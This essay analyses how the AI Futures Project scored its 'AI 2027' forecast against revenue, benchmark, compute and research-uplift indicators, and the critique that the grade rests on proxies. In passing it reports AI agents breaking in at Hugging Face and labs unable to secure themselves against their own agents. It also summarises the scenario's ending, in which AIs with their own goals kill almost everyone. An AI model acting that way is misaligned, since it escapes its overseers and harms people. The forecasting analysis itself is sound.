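# Scoring AI timeline forecasts by benchmark scores and data-centre construction

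## How a forecast can be scored before its date arrives

An AI timeline forecast predicts when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as writing all of an AI company's software without human programmers. Nobody can mark the forecast right or wrong until its date arrives, but some forecasters also predict figures for the years before then, such as how much electricity AI data centres will draw or how much money AI companies will earn, and anyone can check those as they fall due. An *indicator* is a quantity that people can measure now and compare with a forecaster's prediction. If a forecaster expected an indicator to double in six months and it took twelve, it is moving at half the forecast speed. This is a *pace multiplier* of 0.5 (1 means on pace), and the simplest correction is to make the rest of the schedule twice as long.

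The best-known forecast to be scored this way is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced it. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who handled the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to appeal to a wide audience.

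### The AI 2027 storyline

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which stands for whichever American developer is ahead. In mid-2025 the first AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) go on sale as personal assistants, and they bungle many of the tasks people give them. Coding agents do better and sometimes save programmers hours or days. By the end of the year OpenBrain is building data centres that can train a model with $10^{28}$ arithmetic operations, compared with about $2 \cdot 10^{25}$ for GPT-4, and it has chosen to focus on AIs that speed up AI research.

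That bet starts to show results in early 2026, when OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI help. Late in the year a cheaper model throws the job market for junior software engineers into turmoil. In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and in February Chinese spies steal it. By March OpenBrain has a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the best human coder's job on the tasks involved in AI research, only faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. With AI labour driving the research, the later milestones come quickly. By August an AI can do the same for every cognitive task in AI research, by November it is vastly better at that research than any human, and in December it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Those dates come from the ending in which the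 company keeps racing and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other ending the company slows down for a few months and keeps control of its systems.

The year in *AI 2027* was its writers' single most likely one, but most of them put their median (the halfway point of their probability) later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the post that launched the scenario on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the rapid self-improvement central to the scenario had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, and that other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as something like an "80th percentile fast" case. Somewhat slower progress than *AI 2027* describes would therefore roughly match what its writers expected.

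### Why the central claim is still open

In October 2026, the first of the scenario's 2027 milestones, the superhuman coder, is five months away. If the scenario is right, superintelligence follows only nine months after that, so anyone who waits for the first milestone before judging the forecast will have very little time to act. To judge it sooner, readers have to use what it implied about 2025 and 2026.

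For 2025 and 2026, AI Futures Project based its forecast heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and test scores. From 2027 on, it forecast an acceleration, because it expected AI to be doing much of the research by then. It called that period far less predictable, and allowed that the acceleration might go up to about five times slower or faster. Indicators from 2025 and 2026 therefore test the straight-line trends, and bear on the acceleration only so far as the same processes drive both. In its first review of the scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether the acceleration would begin in 2027.

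The scoring also needs a target. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that the automation of AI research matters most for the arrival of very capable AI, because improvement could speed up sharply after that. He expects coding to be automated first, so the target is an AI that automates coding and then the rest of AI research.

Since *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project has replaced its first milestone, the *superhuman coder*, with a somewhat easier one, the *automated coder*. A leading AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's forecasting model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), an AI counts as an automated coder if a project with no human coders, using the AI on 5% of the company's computing power, goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. A superhuman coder had to match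 a company with 30 copies of each of its coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast.

### Four kinds of indicator

People compare four kinds of quantities with *AI 2027*. The values below come from the scenario and the group's own review of it.

| Kind | Example | Value in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Peak power of AI computing worldwide | 38 gigawatts in 2026 |
| Test scores | Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix | 85% by mid-2025 |
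| Money | Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion in 2026 |
| Effects on work | Speed-up of AI research due to AI | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 |

Inputs are what companies put into making AI: chips, the power to run them, and *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Counting operations alone understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. Forecasters therefore also use *effective compute*, which AXRP's guest defined as training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and better data. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the operations, a training run of $10^{27}$ operations that uses it counts as $2 \cdot 10^{27}$ operations of effective compute. Outsiders can try to count chips and power because they are physical, but they have to estimate the multiplier for algorithms.

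Test scores come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models. Most benchmarks are useful only briefly, because models soon get nearly everything right and scores stop rising. Two research organisations have built measures meant to last longer.

METR, which tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first find out how long human experts take on each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying them to try. They then run the AI on the same tasks, fit a curve of its success rate against task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon describes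 the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Epoch AI, which gathers data on trends in AI, instead combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The statistics come from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI notes, examiners needed a way to compare students who had sat different papers. Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and the expected score is

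$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models have sat several benchmarks each, the overlaps fix all the values on one scale, and a model earns a higher ECI by doing better on harder tests. Epoch AI itself calls an ECI value, taken alone, "an abstract number": it acquires a meaning only when someone converts it back into expected scores on particular tests.

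The financial measures are AI companies' revenue and their valuations by investors. Revenue is usually given as a *run rate*, which scales current revenue up to a full year, so $5 billion in one month is a run rate of $60 billion. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue for the calendar year. In the scenario, OpenBrain's revenue in 2026 is $35 billion, but its run rate reaches $55 billion.

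The last kind is effects on work, where two quantities are easy to confuse. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. *AI research uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up progress in AI software research and development as a whole. *AI 2027* calls this second quantity the "AI R&D progress multiplier". At an AI research uplift of 1.5, a company makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

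AI research uplift is normally smaller than coding uplift, because researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to run. Suppose a research group spends half its time writing code and half waiting for results, and AI doubles its coding speed. Work that took two days now takes one and a half, so a coding uplift of 2 produces a research uplift of about 1.33. The effect is more extreme in the scenario, where in March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. AI research uplift also excludes growth in computing power, to which the scenario's writers attribute about half of all AI progress. When OpenBrain's uplift reaches 10, they estimate that overall progress is about 5 times as fast.

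### Direct measures and proxies

A firm might choose bookkeepers by their marks in an accounting exam. This works for a while, since people who understand accounts tend to do well in both the exam and the job. Then candidates start drilling on past papers, and their marks go up. The new recruits are no better at the job than the old ones, because it also involves chasing missing receipts and noticing that a supplier has billed twice, which the past papers don't test. The mark still accurately measures how well someone does in the exam, but it was only ever a *proxy* for how well they would do the job, meaning an indicator that stands in for the thing of interest without measuring it.

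The firm could also ask how many hours a candidate studied (an input) or what her last employer paid her (money). Or it could hire her and see how much sooner the monthly accounts close. That is an effect on the work, and it comes closest to what the firm wanted to know.

Whether an indicator is direct or indirect depends on what is being forecast. Someone planning power stations wants to know how much electricity data centres will use, so gigawatts are a *direct measure* and a coding benchmark is nearly useless. An investor may care about revenue for its own sake. If the forecast is about AI that automates coding and then AI research, coding uplift is about as direct a measure as one could have of progress on the first step, and AI research uplift of progress on the second. Revenue is less direct, since customers pay for many things besides code. Benchmark scores are also less direct, since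 they record performance on tasks that someone chose and tidied up beforehand. So is data-centre construction, which is a means of making a better model but may not produce one. These are differences of degree, and one could argue about whether revenue or a good coding benchmark is more direct.

A long time horizon on software tasks is decent evidence of what a model can do in software, but poor evidence of what it can do in physical tasks. METR (2026) reports that when its researchers applied the time-horizon method outside software, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in the real world, it puts the horizon of one model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, at about two minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, acknowledges the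 wider problem at the start of its abstract, where it says that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear".

AI Futures Project does not dispute this. Its 2025 model extrapolates METR's time horizons, but in its account of the model it concedes that benchmarks are "only a proxy for real-world abilities". Kokotajlo adds there that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed. He would want a high-quality study every six months for several years. Benchmark scores arrive with every new model, while estimates of uplift are scarce and rest heavily on judgement, so a grader who wants many data points before the forecast's date has to rely on proxies.

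AI Futures Project judged in February 2026 that the quantities it could measure had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, objects that this figure mainly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are not directly related to what AI can do in the real world. Kokotajlo replies that the companies' revenue is fairly directly related to real-world ability and has since overtaken the forecast.

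## The case for a basket of indicators

To produce the 65% figure that Newman objects to, AI Futures Project took fifteen numerical predictions from its scenario, estimated the pace of real progress on each, and averaged the results. A grade made this way doesn't rest on any single prediction, but the grader's choice of predictions and averaging method can change the result by ten points or more.

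### The method

AI Futures Project sets out four steps. The forecaster writes a concrete, detailed story of the years ahead and waits. Later she checks whether events are roughly following the story and, if they are, estimates how fast they are moving compared with it. Finally, she speeds up or slows down the rest of her forecast to match.

The pace multiplier in the third step only makes sense if events are roughly following the story at a different speed. If AIs had become superb at biology but stayed hopeless at programming, a multiplier of 0.6 would not describe how events differed from *AI 2027*. So the grader has to check whether events broadly match the story before calculating anything, and predictions without numbers are useful for that.

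The first step is hard because a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong in its details. Lifland told AXRP that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but a specific one, even if unlikely, gives people something to test and argue with. The team wrote down what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing and how far governments get involved, and picked something plausible for the rest. For example, Lifland thought the scenario's account of what goals the AIs end up with had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

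Always choosing the most likely event produces a scenario with too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of an astonishing event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chooses the most likely outcome each month will never include one, although the chance of at least one in two years is about 52%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few such events. A grader should therefore expect many of the scenario's details to be wrong, and shouldn't read much into any one of them.

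The numbers in the scenario also come from different stages of the project. The forecast of computing power came early, and the writers used it in the story more or less unchanged. The detailed forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how quickly superintelligence would follow, came later. By then, Lifland says, moving the milestones to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. The scenario's dates mostly reflect what Kokotajlo expected when the project began in early 2024, before his median forecast moved later.

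### How to calculate a pace

Let $t_0$ be the scenario's publication date, in April 2025. Let $t_s$ be the date on which an indicator reaches some value in the scenario, and $t_r$ the date on which it really gets there. The pace is scenario time divided by real time:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{t_s - t_0}{t_r - t_0}$$

OpenAI's valuation is a simple case. Investors valued the company at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it in October. The rise takes two to three months in the scenario but took six in reality, so the pace is between a third and a half. Lifland has given the score as 44%, which matches the formula if the June prediction is dated to about the 20th. To project the scenario forward, AI Futures Project divides the time from April 2025 to a milestone in the scenario by the pace.

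The "65%" figure compares the pace of AI progress with the predicted pace, not AI's level with the predicted level. Suppose a forecaster expects something to double in a year, and it grows by only half. It has reached 75% of the predicted value. On a steady exponential path, though, it should have grown by half after about seven months, so it has moved at 0.58 of the predicted pace. If it hadn't grown at all, it would still be at 50% of the predicted value, with a pace of zero.

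The formula can go badly wrong when the starting value is uncertain, as it did with AI research uplift. The team wrote the scenario before METR published its trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI. After seeing that result, the team decided that its estimate of uplift in early 2025 had been too high. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start. That counted as almost no progress along the scenario's timeline, so uplift scored 17%, even though the team believes that uplift grew significantly during the year. One of the writers, replying to a reader below AI Futures Project's post, called the grade arguably too harsh for this reason. The forecast was wrong about the level of uplift by a good deal more than about its rate of growth.

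Valuations have a different problem. A private company's official valuation changes when it raises money or sells shares, so a grader can get very different results just before and just after a deal. In the February grading, valuations were progressing at less than half the scenario's pace. A few months later, Lifland said they had roughly caught up with the scenario, which has the leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026.

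### The February 2026 grade

AI Futures Project published its first grading on 12 February 2026, with a cut-off at the end of 2025. That excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, two models released that month, though one of the writers doubted that they would have changed the result by much. The scores and verdicts that the team has made public are these:

| Indicator | *AI 2027* | Outcome | Pace |
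|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Run rate of $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 44% |
| AI research uplift | Growth from a level the team later revised down | About the original starting level | 17% |
| 80% time horizon | Curve from a model run at the scenario's speed | Slightly ahead of the curve | 104%, or 66% against a curve first published with an error |
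| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Behind |
| Computing power | Seven predictions | Largest training run possibly behind | Mostly on pace |

Revenue and valuation formed one category, which scored 80%. If that score is a simple average of the two, revenue must have scored about 116%.

The indicators disagree a great deal, so the overall figure depends on how they are averaged. AI Futures Project first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, using both means and medians. This gave results between 58% and 66%, which is where the "roughly 65%" comes from. Combining all fifteen predictions directly, without grouping them by category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

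The gap comes largely from computing power, which accounts for seven of the fifteen predictions and was mostly on pace. For example, if a basket has three predictions about computing power that score 100% and one about uplift that scores 20%, the average across the four predictions is 80%, but the average across the two categories is 60%, because the three computing power predictions together count once.

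The team preferred categories because it didn't want computing power to dominate. Most of its uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive concerns how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and it has indicators that track capability more directly. A plain average would have given computing power nearly half the weight, and the team rejected that method for much the same reason that Newman gives in his complaint about data-centre construction. The choice also made reality look further behind the scenario, so it is hard to accuse the team of picking the method that flattered it. The team published both sets of figures, so a reader who thinks computing power deserves more weight can use the higher ones.

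Self-grading is more of a worry for uplift than for a company's reported revenue or valuation, which anyone can look up. To score uplift, the writers compared their guess about the present with their own earlier guess about the past.

### The grade since then

The AI Futures Project published a new grading on 16 August 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It estimates that events are moving at roughly 70-90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which indicators one includes and how one averages them.

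AI Futures Project says it also changed the basket. The new grade leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, the computing-power predictions for late 2025, and a prediction about the computing budget of the largest Chinese AI company, for which the team had too little data. It also splits uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research, in two. In the scenario, the leading company uses better models internally than it sells, so uplift is larger for its own staff than for people with the public models. In February the team compared a single estimate with both predictions, but in August it estimated the two separately.

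Some of the rise from 65% may therefore come from the new basket. SWE-bench Verified was one of the slower indicators in February, so dropping it raises the average. Dropping the late-2025 computing-power predictions probably lowers it a little, since most of those were on pace. There is a decent argument for dropping both, because a target from mid-2025 is poor evidence of how fast AI is moving a year later. But someone who wants to know how good the forecast was, and not just how fast AI is moving now, should keep the old misses in. Revenue also grew faster than in the scenario in the meantime, so the new basket doesn't explain the whole rise.

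Uplift was still well behind the other indicators in August, partly because of the revised starting point. The team counts this as a real way the world is behind schedule, but concedes that "pace" describes uplift less naturally than the other indicators.

The biggest miss was public salience, meaning how much the public cares about AI. The survey the team had chosen to measure it showed no progress. The team wondered whether they had chosen badly, since AI seemed to them much more salient than a year earlier. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on the forum LessWrong trusted the survey more than the team's impressions. He argued that the team mostly meet people who are already interested in AI, and that the wider public had barely noticed that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

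One of the writers largely agreed. He said that anyone who knows nothing else should trust the measure the team chose in advance over the team's sense of how things are going, because such impressions are biased. He also questioned whether the team should have included public awareness when estimating timelines. It is relevant to whether *AI 2027* was a good forecast overall, but it doesn't affect how soon AI becomes capable.

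Removing an indicator that only tests a forecast's storyline, and has no bearing on its date, seems logically sound. But removing it after it has come out badly will raise the grade, whatever the reason for removing it. It would be cleaner to sort the indicators beforehand into those that bear on the date and those that only test the storyline, and to publish a grade for each group.

A further update on 10 November 2026 reassessed one indicator rather than regrading the whole basket. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put this indicator five months ahead of *AI 2027*. By the formula above, the indicator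 had covered 24 months of scenario time in 19 months of real time, a pace of about 1.26.

This is a startling change from nine months earlier, when a closely related indicator scored 17%. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the February score was the team's own judgement about research on algorithms and software, while METR, an outside organisation, estimated AI progress as a whole. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. It would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. In the scenario, uplift reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026, which corresponds to roughly 1.45 for progress as a whole, since computing power supplies about half of all progress. The low end of METR's range would therefore put the world behind the scenario on this indicator, while its central estimate puts the world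 five months ahead.

The team nevertheless changed its forecasts sharply. All its forecasters now thought a *superhuman AI researcher* was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but kept his probability for 2027 a little under 50%. He also asked why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace.

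### Predictions without numbers

The February post also goes through the scenario's text passage by passage, and AI Futures Project judged most of these qualitative predictions to be on pace. One clear hit is the prediction that few people would end up using the personal assistants of mid-2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, with an announcement that showed it booking a trip on Expedia, and it struggled to find widespread use. This prediction had a date and could easily have failed.

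Other predictions were much safer. The scenario describes companies training a model to follow a written list of rules and goals, but the team admits that this was already true when it published, so the forecast should get no credit for it. A few grades also look generous. For example, the team counted the prediction about bioweapons knowledge as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader commented on AI Futures Project's post that the companies had done so as a precaution, and that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need.

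There were misses in 2025 as well. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team estimated the real lead among American companies at two months at most. Another reader pointed out that companies seemed to release their best coding models within about a month of having them, whereas the story had led him to expect at least four months of secret progress. One of the writers agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

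The clearest miss was the scenario's mid-2026 passage "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority. AI Futures Project concedes that its members aren't experts on China, but thinks they would probably have heard if this had happened. The event matters a lot to the story, because the race with China gives the American company a strong reason not to slow down. It matters less to the timeline, since the American company is well ahead of China and would reach its milestones first anyway.

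Some details from the same part of the scenario were more accurate. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind, and the team measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index as about seven months in one version of its August post and four months in another. The team still thought the scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of computing power was reasonable. But the American companies had not reached the level of security described in the scenario, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could yet protect itself against its own AI agents.

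*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outsider's LessWrong post from about a year after the scenario, attempts a more systematic count. Of 53 predictions, it classes 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of the total, which the author calls broadly in line with the team's 65%. I don't think the two figures are comparable, because the tracker measures the share of predictions that are doing well and the team's pace multiplier measures speed. If everything in the scenario were happening at exactly 65% of the predicted speed, every dated prediction would be late, and a strict grader would mark nearly all of them as behind. The tracker is decent evidence that events are following roughly the right course, which is the condition in the third step, but it can't confirm the multiplier.

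### Why the team grades an imperfect basket

AI Futures Project presents the grading as a way to forecast in addition to its existing methods. The team had worked hard to make its predictions concrete enough to be proved wrong, and checking them puts that work to use. Without the check, the forecasters would have only their models and their impressions, and the exchange about public salience shows why they don't fully trust their impressions.

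The case for using several indicators is that each one has faults. When the AI Futures Project chose indicators for its forecasting model in August, it gave the most weight to coding uplift, because it has a clearer idea of how much uplift an automated coder would produce. But uplift is hard to measure. Time horizons are easier to measure, yet the team doesn't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability, and it also depends on factors such as profit margins and the share of computing power a company devotes to serving customers. If the indicators have different faults, an error in one will have a limited effect on the average.

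This argument is weaker where indicators share a fault. SWE-bench Verified and METR's time horizons are both built from software tasks that someone selected and can score. If AIs do better on such tasks than on ordinary work, both indicators will overstate their abilities, and averaging won't correct the error. Averaging also hides disagreement between indicators. An average of 65% suggests steady progress at about two-thirds of the forecast pace, but the individual scores ranged from 17% to over 100%.

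The other advantage of the basket is that the team committed itself beforehand, which limits but doesn't eliminate its freedom to choose evidence after seeing the results. Apart from SWE-bench Verified and coding time horizons, the benchmarks that AI Futures Project now considers most important didn't exist when it wrote the scenario, so it made no predictions about them. Even for time horizons the target is unclear. A path at the scenario's speed reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 in the model the team used in 2025, but about a year in its newer model. A two-month horizon at that point would be well ahead of schedule by the first model and well behind by the second.

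Kokotajlo gives the grade only a little weight in his own forecast. In August he noted that projecting the scenario forward at 75% speed gave a date for the automated coder close to those he got from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. The agreement reassured him somewhat, though the basket includes time horizons, revenue and a measure similar to coding uplift, so the methods were bound to agree to some extent. He then moved his forecast one month earlier because of the grade.

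## The case that the grade rests on the wrong measures

In spring 2026, Steve Newman, chairman and president of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, published an article on Second Thoughts that used *AI 2027* to frame a wider disagreement about where AI is heading. He isn't a sceptic about AI in general, and when a reader asked why he thought a singularity (a period of runaway technological change) was almost certain within a few decades, he pointed to an earlier essay giving his reasons.

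His objection to the 65% grade is narrower. He argues that AI research uplift is the most important component of the forecast, and AI Futures Project gave it a score of only 17%. In his view, the overall grade "primarily reflects" benchmark scores, data-centre construction and other things that don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. He acknowledged the 80% score for revenue and valuation, which he described as a score for revenue, and thought it might be too low.

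Uplift deserves to be singled out because the scenario's events in 2027 depend on AIs doing most of the work of AI research. If AIs passed every coding test and companies built every data centre on time, but researchers worked no faster than before, most of the indicators would be on pace and superintelligence would still not arrive in 2027.

### The replies

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments below the article. Lifland said the point about uplift was reasonable to bring up, but that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the team's figure is "more of an educated guess". Both attributed the low score mainly to the team's revised estimate for April 2025. Kokotajlo described the result as a line with about the slope they had expected, but shifted down. Lifland said he hadn't been sure how best to handle this in the calculation.

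They also disagreed with Newman about revenue. Kokotajlo wrote that AI companies' revenue is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities", and that it had risen above the scenario's figure since the grading. Lifland pointed out that the 80% was an average of revenue and valuation, and that revenue alone was already ahead of the scenario in February.

Newman thanked them, said he should have contacted them before publishing, and admitted the uplift figure had confused him. He added two corrections to the article. After Lifland objected, he also softened a sentence about how much rival views of AI's future differ in their near-term predictions. He didn't withdraw his view that uplift matters most, and nothing in the replies required him to.

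### What the 17% measures

The replies are inconsistent about what the 17% figure for uplift means. Lifland wrote that uplift's pace was "17% slower" than predicted, and that uplift was not at 17% of its predicted level. This would be a pace multiplier of 0.83, close to on schedule. Kokotajlo treated 17% as the pace itself, a multiplier of 0.17, and warned readers against concluding that uplift was really growing that slowly.

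Kokotajlo's reading fits the other evidence much better. AI Futures Project's revision left almost no progress to count, which implies a pace near zero. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the pace of uplift as "so much lower than the others".

The overall grade offers another way to check the uplift figure. Suppose the February basket had four equally weighted categories: computing power, benchmarks, money and uplift. Money scored 80%, and we can assume 100% for computing power, which the team called mostly on pace. If uplift had scored 83%, benchmarks would have needed an average between −31% and 1% to produce the published total of 58-66%. But one of the benchmark indicators, METR's 80% time horizon, scored 104%, or 66% against the older curve. If uplift scored 17%, benchmarks need an average between 35% and 67%, which is plausible for a mixture of that time-horizon score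 and a poor result on SWE-bench Verified. Lifland's "17% slower" therefore looks like a slip, though confirming that would take the individual entries in the team's spreadsheet.

The two readings of the slow pace also lead to very different forecasts. An indicator moving at 17% of the scenario's pace covers about a month and a half of scenario time in the nine months from April to December 2025, which leaves it seven and a half months behind. If that pace continued, the scenario's superhuman coder would arrive in mid-2036 instead of March 2027. If Kokotajlo is right that uplift started lower than expected but is growing about as fast as expected, the delay stays at seven and a half months, and the superhuman coder arrives in autumn 2027.

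A weaker version of Newman's point still holds. The forecast assumed too high a starting level, and that error makes the scenario late. The claim that growth since then has been about as fast as expected also comes from the forecasters themselves, who had little data on it. But the 17% is poor evidence that AI's effect on research is growing at a sixth of the expected speed.

### How much the disputed measures contribute

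To test Newman's word "primarily", the table below recalculates the February grade with some indicators left out. It keeps the assumption of four equal categories and treats computing power as exactly on pace. The right-hand column starts from the team's 75% mean, which counts all fifteen predictions equally. In that column, "benchmarks" means SWE-bench Verified and the 80% time horizon, and SWE-bench's pace could be anything from 0% to 50%.

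| Indicators included | Averaged by category | Averaged by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All (as published) | 58-66% | 75% |
| All except computing power | 44-55% | 53% |
| All except benchmarks | 66% | 75-81% |
| Money and uplift only | 49% | 49-59% |
| Uplift only | 17% | 17% |

The right-hand column shows a range for money and uplift because uplift can count as one prediction or two. The scenario gave separate uplift figures for public and internal models.

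"Primarily" is a fair description of what went into the grade. Computing power and benchmarks account for two of the four categories and at least nine of the fifteen predictions. They supply about 60% of the total score when it is averaged by category and about 70% when it is averaged by prediction.

The evidence doesn't support both halves of Newman's complaint equally, though. Computing power did raise the grade, since the average by prediction falls from 75% to 53% without it. The 53% figure assumes that computing power was exactly on pace. If its true average was 90%, the remaining predictions average 62%. An average below 100% is quite possible, because the team's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

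Leaving benchmarks out gives about the same grade or a slightly higher one, because the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% by less than a fifth of the forecast gain. A writer on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found a similar pattern in predictions registered in December 2024 for the end of 2025. These were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. The writer noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate real-world usefulness.

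Removing both measures Newman named leaves a grade of about 50-60%. That is below 65% but much closer to it than to 17%. Getting near 17% requires discarding money as well and relying on uplift alone.

The gap had also narrowed by the time Newman wrote. Lifland said in his reply that valuations were about on trend and that revenue was further ahead than in February. If valuation scores 100% and revenue stays at about 116%, the two money measures average 108%. Averaging that with an uplift score still at 17% gives 62%, almost the same as the grade Newman was criticising. The August regrade dropped many of the predictions he had objected to, and the grade was still higher. Revenue had grown in the meantime, but the result makes it hard to argue that those predictions had inflated the earlier grade.

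### When a proxy stops working

Recalculating the average shows how much each indicator contributes, but a grade that barely changes with the choice of indicators could still mislead if none of them tracked the thing being forecast. A proxy supports a forecast only while it tracks the target. A strong past correlation is some evidence that it does, but the link can fail when something new starts to affect the proxy.

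Medical researchers have studied this problem carefully because they often can't wait to see whether a treatment saves lives. They measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour, and hope that a drug which improves it will also improve survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. If $T$ is the true outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment a patient received, then

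$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help her predict the true outcome any better.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic case of a surrogate measure that failed. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would prevent deaths. The trial's investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned such patients to the drug or a placebo. The 1991 results covered two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they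 suppressed the extra beats.

Extra heartbeats did predict death in untreated patients. They stopped being a good guide once doctors changed them directly, using drugs that also affected the heart in other ways.

For a benchmark, the way a company obtained its model's score corresponds to the treatment. Suppose two models both score 80% on a set of software bugs, but one company trained its model on thousands of very similar bugs. If that model is less useful to working programmers than the other, the score fails Prentice's condition, because knowing how the company got it changes what one should expect of the model. The comparison with CAST is limited, because the drugs killed people, whereas training a model on test-like tasks may only help it less with other work than the score suggests. CAST still shows why a grader has to recheck the link between score and usefulness when the way people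 produce the score changes.

AI companies advertise benchmark results when they release models, so they have a strong incentive to raise their scores by training for the tests. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law is now usually given a more general form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports growing questions about how reliable benchmarks are, even as scores rise across language, reasoning, coding and mathematics.

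Goodhart's law gives a grader reason to suspect that scores are too high, so it is a better argument against the time-horizon result, which was on or near the forecast pace, than against the SWE-bench Verified result. If companies were training for SWE-bench and scores still fell far short of the forecast, the shortfall is more convincing evidence that progress was slower than predicted, unless faulty tests in the benchmark were holding scores down.

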